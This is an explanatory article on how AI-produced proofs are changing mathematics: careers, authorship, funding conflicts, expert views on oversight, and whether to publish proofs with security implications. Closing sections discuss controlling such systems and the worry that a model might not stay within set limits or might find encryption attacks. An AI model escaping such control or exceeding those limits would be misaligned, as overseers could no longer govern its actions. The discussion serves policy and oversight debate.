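A group of symplectic geometers has published advice for doctoral students and their supervisors. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI in science, the group wants researchers to decide which questions matter and check every AI-generated result themselves. Checking becomes the student's main protection against a wrong proof, so supervisors need to leave enough time for it.

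Laura DeMarco, who directs undergraduate studies in mathematics at Harvard, said the department was "working hard" to decide how AI fits into a collaborative subject. She was still optimistic about the future of mathematics as "a community of explorers".

### Jobs and hiring

Young researchers are much less optimistic. Brandenberger and colleagues received 268 survey responses from graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of the 266 who answered a question about their plans, 186 (69.9%) said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

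Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% of respondents expected AI to make academic posts harder to get. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article about the survey, reports that more than three quarters felt less motivated to do research, and that over half of those who used AI for research did not enjoy it.

Many nevertheless pay for these tools. Of the 181 respondents who said how they paid for subscriptions, 62% used their own money. DeepTech writes that about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro out of their stipends, but Brandenberger and colleagues asked about models and payment separately, so an advisor or university may pay for some of those subscriptions.

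The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, and nearly all the responses came in before OpenAI's release, so it mostly measures the effect of earlier news, including the Navier–Stokes proof. Brandenberger and others circulated it through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and they warn readers not to treat it as rigorous data. Worried people may have been more likely to respond, so 69.9% could be too high for young mathematicians in general. Those who said they were less likely to stay may also end up staying.

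Respondents described their fears in written answers. One imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI computing for a professor and a $40,000 postdoc. Another expected employers to demand dozens of papers from people who barely understand them. A third worried that if hiring criteria stay the same, the job market will become a "big class struggle" between those who can afford the best models and those who can't.

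Harvard CMSA wants departments to change those criteria. It says theorem production has been the main measure of achievement for decades, and recommends also giving credit for exposition, new questions, formalization and work on shared projects. Applicants could submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics. Departments might also accept research statements that leave out future plans. The summit's report gives no reason for this last suggestion, but a list of planned problems could be out of date before the job starts, or other people could use it to write AI prompts.

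Etingof and Gerovitch would rely more on talks, discussion and mentoring when hiring, and less on papers as proof of ability. They want to end what they call an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on publication records and on who proved something first.

Such methods would make it harder for applicants to get jobs with papers they don't understand. But the methods take more time, and Harvard CMSA accepts that faculty will have more work during the transition. Committees may also favor confident speakers over better mathematicians. A published theorem at least gave unknown applicants something a distant committee could check.

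New criteria also don't create jobs. Etingof and Gerovitch expect universities to keep needing teachers, and point out that endowments, which usually can't be redirected, fund some mathematics positions. This suggests that some positions will remain, but it is little reassurance to someone applying for one of the few available this year.

### Who is the author?

By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share had been 4% in April and 25% in August. If the two counts are comparable, the share doubled in about three months.

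In August, only 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, so most disclosures of AI use concerned smaller tasks. The counts depend on authors' honesty and how they interpret the rules. Part of the increase may come from authors reporting use they would previously have left out.

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wants journals to require detailed disclosures of AI use. He begins *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) by disclosing that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to check facts, find examples and legal precedents, recall words from their definitions, and help with the bibliography, but wrote the text himself. Readers learn much more from these details than from a statement that the author used AI.

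Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University opened every new preprint in two fields during one week in September and recorded any statement about AI, as he describes in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026). He also planned to contact some of the authors and very politely remind them of their responsibility to report their methods.

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for people, not AI systems. It grew out of a week-long workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025 with 60 participants from 10 countries. Sixteen of them began the draft and released the final version on 2 June 2026, as one of them recalls in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Kra also helped draft the declaration.

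Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* answers that the declaration's support for "the humanity of authorship" is a political position, not a logical consequence of some universal idea of an author. On this view, mathematicians can reserve authorship for people because they want people to remain responsible for the subject, whatever machines can do.

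The two companies with the best-known results do not follow this rule. OpenAI signs papers with the company's name, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author, according to Quanta.

OpenAI's practice at least identifies an organization that can correct or withdraw a paper, as OpenAI did with three of the October manuscripts. But readers can't learn from a company name who chose the problem, wrote the prompt or checked the result. Anthropic's practice makes it clear that a model did the work, but Claude can't take responsibility for a mistake as a person can, so readers still need to know whom to contact.

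Most mathematicians face a simpler version of the problem, because they use models that anyone can buy. Computational Complexity (2026) argued in May that a model becomes a tool once its maker releases it, so someone who solves an open problem with it, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but doesn't have to list the company as a coauthor.

The same post then gives the example of two people writing a paper together by email. One discovers that the other, a student, has mostly been sending the emails to ChatGPT and returning its replies. The student should be removed as an author, but it would feel strange to call the remaining person the only author. Treating the model as a tool gives a clear answer, with one author and a disclosure of the AI use, but it hides how much of the thinking that author did not do.

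Harvard CMSA suggests borrowing a practice from the laboratory sciences, where papers can list who did the analysis, validation, writing or fundraising. When the roles are unclear, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if it has been checked by Lean or by another AI. A manuscript that no person understands would therefore belong in a separate repository for AI-generated results.

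### Who pays for the workshops?

OpenAI has promised to fund workshops itself. It and Anthropic are also the two AI companies helping to pay for the Simons Foundation's $15 million program, according to Torres. Both are contributing computing and access to their tools. The foundation will choose projects through an open call, and some of the money will pay for workshops on standards for evaluating AI.

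Torres points out a conflict of interest, since the companies that supply the tools also help pay for the standards meant to govern them. The conflict is small for a workshop where specialists go through a proof from October. It is more serious when participants have to decide how much a company should disclose, especially if their own research depends on free access to its models.

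## What did Stéphane Mallat and other experts say about human oversight?

Stéphane Mallat is a French mathematician and computer scientist best known for wavelets, which break a signal into short waves of different sizes. It is unclear whether he has commented publicly on OpenAI's October manuscripts or on how people should supervise the model that wrote them. His short book on the mathematics of AI came out at about the same time as the manuscripts, but it can't be a response to them because a review of it appeared on 28 September, eight days before their release.

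Other experts did speak about oversight that autumn, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted people to check and understand the proofs. Experts also disagreed about who should decide what to publish and when, and some were concerned about whether people will stay in control of systems that can do such research. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by publishing every proof at once when nobody understands them.

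### What Mallat's book is about

In *Mathématiques de l'intelligence pas si artificielle*, Mallat invites readers to step back from the current frenzy about AI, according to a review of the same title (FA, 2026). He traces his career from early symbolic AI through information coding and wavelets, which became important for the JPEG 2000 image format, to neural networks. The publisher, CNRS Editions, describes AI on its page for the book as the result of a long quest to understand information and how knowledge forms. The book ends with a plea for teaching, and Mallat has proposed long projects for secondary-school classes.

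This treats the mathematics inside AI as something the general public can learn, but it isn't an argument about oversight. Understanding that mathematics is also different from understanding a proof that an AI system wrote. A number theorist can follow every line of the proof about zeros beyond 7/8 without knowing how a neural network works, and an engineer who knows the network well may not be able to follow the proof.

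### Checking the proofs and understanding them

At Harvard in mid-November, Terence Tao asked mathematicians to move to "maths 2.0", Lausson (2026) reported in *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »*. Tao wants them to stop judging one another by the number of problems they have solved and to judge people at the blackboard instead. According to Lausson's summary, his reason is that AI produces proofs faster than people understand them.

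Listeners at a blackboard talk can interrupt to ask where the proof uses a particular assumption or what happens in a simple case, and a speaker who has read only the abstract won't have an answer. Tao's proposal tests people rather than AI systems, but it could still improve the supervision of AI mathematics. More mathematicians would have a reason to work through the October proofs if explaining one earned as much credit as finding a proof used to.

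If that took a specialist three months for each of the 372 results, to use an illustrative figure, the whole release would take one person 93 years. By comparison, the model's successful attempts used the equivalent of about 1,116 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or 46 days. A group of 93 suitable specialists could finish in a year if they did nothing else, but they would fall behind if companies published a collection like this every few months.

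Lean can check a fully formalized proof before any person understands the argument, as happened with the Unique Games Conjecture. This can replace much of the human work of catching wrong theorems, though someone still has to read the formal statement. It doesn't help people who want oversight so that mathematicians understand the proofs.

Cédric Villani won the Fields Medal in 2010 and later wrote a report on AI policy for the French government. *Cédric Villani salue l'IA* (Vernet, 2026), an article published on a small French news site two days after the release, reports that he calls AI in mathematics a mathematical revolution without precedent in four centuries. But he distinguishes fast calculation from understanding, a view close to Tao's.

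Aaronson wants people to understand the proofs because he expects mathematicians to find new uses for the ideas in them. He therefore wants to keep human understanding at the center of research, unless people are content to leave that work to AI models too.

That exception weakens the practical argument, because if AI models can also find the applications, people could benefit without anyone understanding the proofs. There would then have to be another reason to insist on understanding. One is that somebody has to judge whether an application is safe, which is hard if they can't follow the idea behind it.

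### Gabriel Peyré's less worried view

Gabriel Peyré, a mathematician at the French research organization CNRS, wrote his doctoral thesis under Mallat, though his views don't show what Mallat thinks. In November he and the journalist Grégory Fléchet prepared *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »* (Peyré, 2026) for the CNRS magazine. In it, Peyré accepts that AI can now find proofs that would have escaped him. He had followed reasoning models for more than a year and a half but had not imagined they would get this far so quickly. He understands why colleagues feel dizzy when an answer they have sought for years arrives overnight.

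But Peyré thinks the question of whether people or machines do mathematics better makes little sense and that the answer matters little. He most values talking with a colleague and noticing that one idea could explain two problems they had thought were far apart. They then work out what connects the problems and gradually build a concept that other mathematicians can use. Proofs are essential to this work, but someone also has to ask good questions and sense which connections are worth pursuing.

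The October release both supports and challenges this view. Roman Sauer found his own technique in the solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as two problems can be. So the model could apply one idea to two distant problems, which is close to the skill Peyré describes. However, it was Sauer who noticed what the solutions had in common. Probably no agent compared them, because the standard procedure gave each problem to a separate agent.

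This may only reflect how OpenAI ran the model. The company could give an agent all 372 results and ask which share an idea, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how well that would work. If it worked very well, Peyré's description of what mathematicians enjoy would still be true, but it would be less reassuring about what they are needed for.

### Deciding what to publish

On 6 October, OpenAI put hundreds of manuscripts online for anyone to read. On 26 October, it announced that its models had proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, about Yang–Mills theory, but it let only five physicists read the proof. They included a Nobel laureate and the person who wrote the problem's official statement, according to Lausson (2026), in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique*.

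Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. The prize problem is to prove that a mathematically consistent theory of this kind exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time, and that its lightest particle has a mass above 0. OpenAI announced only the existence part.

There is a good case for showing a proof to a few experts first, as journals do with referees. Careful early readers might have caught the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of the October manuscripts. But a journal's editors choose the referees, while here OpenAI wanted the result accepted and also controlled who could read it. Other mathematicians working on the problem knew that OpenAI had an answer but couldn't learn anything from it.

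In October OpenAI gave everyone access to proofs that few outsiders had checked. For Yang–Mills, it arranged for experts to read the work but gave nobody else access. The company made both decisions itself. The Advisory Group can recommend a different approach, but it can't make OpenAI publish a paper or hold one back.

Publication is also hard to reverse. When OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts, anyone who had downloaded them could still keep and share their copies under the Apache license. This does little harm when a proof is wrong and readers know about the error. A correct proof with a dangerous use would be a much bigger problem, because people could still use it after the paper was withdrawn.

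### When a theorem affects security

A correct proof can still be dangerous to publish, for example if an AI model found a faster way to solve the problems behind lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

A lattice is a regular grid of points. You can reach every whole-number point in the plane by combining the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1). The longer steps (5, 8) and (8, 13) reach exactly the same points, but this is much harder to see. To recover the short step (1, 0), you have to take the first long step 13 times and subtract the second 8 times. A computer finds such combinations immediately in two dimensions, but finding them in hundreds of dimensions is extremely hard, and lattice cryptography relies on problems of this kind.

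The new method might run in quasi-polynomial time, so its number of steps would grow faster than any fixed power of n, the size of the problem, but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. A typical example is n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 1,024, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with about a billion for n³ and 10³⁰⁸ for 2ⁿ. Such an attack could be a huge theoretical advance but still be useless against the keys people use.

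Lean could confirm such a theorem, but cryptographers would have to judge whether anyone's messages were at risk. That would depend on which lattices real systems use, how large their keys are and how much the attack could improve.

If the company published the proof before cryptographers had read it, attackers and defenders would start reading it on the same day. If cryptographers read it first, everyone else would learn about the attack together with an informed judgment of how serious it was, which would be much more useful than a Lean certificate alone.

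The company could also keep the discovery private while others replaced the vulnerable systems. But outsiders would have to take its word that the danger was real, and someone else might find the same attack in the meantime.

OpenAI does not mention a security review in its October announcement. Aaronson, who works on quantum computing and complexity, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, which makes an immediate danger unlikely. But he formed that opinion after the papers were public, too late to hold any of them back.

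### Controlling the systems

Aaronson considers control of AI more important than anything that happens within mathematics. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years and has a new course on AI alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He wants pressure on AI companies over their behavior in research and, "much more consequentially", over how fast they develop AI and whether they solve alignment, to prevent a catastrophe for civilization.

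Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, made a related argument after Anthropic's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He rejects any handover of society to AI, according to Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (2026). He took the proof as a sign that superintelligence is arriving and said the next year would be decisive. His former colleague Yann LeCun was not convinced, and joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny kind of superintelligence.

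LeCun's objection is a good reason not to infer too much from mathematics alone, because a system can be very good at proofs and poor at other things. But the need for control doesn't depend on what people call the system. A model that could find new attacks on encryption would be worth controlling even if it couldn't drive a car.

For the October release, people at OpenAI chose the problems, started the agents and, as Adrien reports, organized the results for publication. For most results, nobody gave the agent further instructions between the prompt and the finished proof, so human control was strongest before and after each run. Readers also can't tell from a list of correct theorems how the model behaves when it is stuck or whether it stays within the limits people set.

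OpenAI alone decides when to release the model. In its October announcement, OpenAI says it wants to "directly empower scientists" and is "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results". It does not explain what "responsibly" means, so readers can't tell which tests the model would have to pass or what result would lead OpenAI to keep it private. It also doesn't give a release date or name anyone outside the company who would have to agree.

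OpenAI cites the planned release as a reason to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics. This conflicts with the Advisory Group's request to stop testing advanced problems on private models, but the possibility of an attack on encryption is a good argument for OpenAI's position. If an internal model found an attack, cryptographers could assess it before people outside the company could use that model to look for others. A company that tested only public models might discover this ability at the same time as its customers.

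That is a strong reason to test a private model on cryptography, but a much weaker reason to give it about 4,000 open problems, most of which probably have nothing to do with security.
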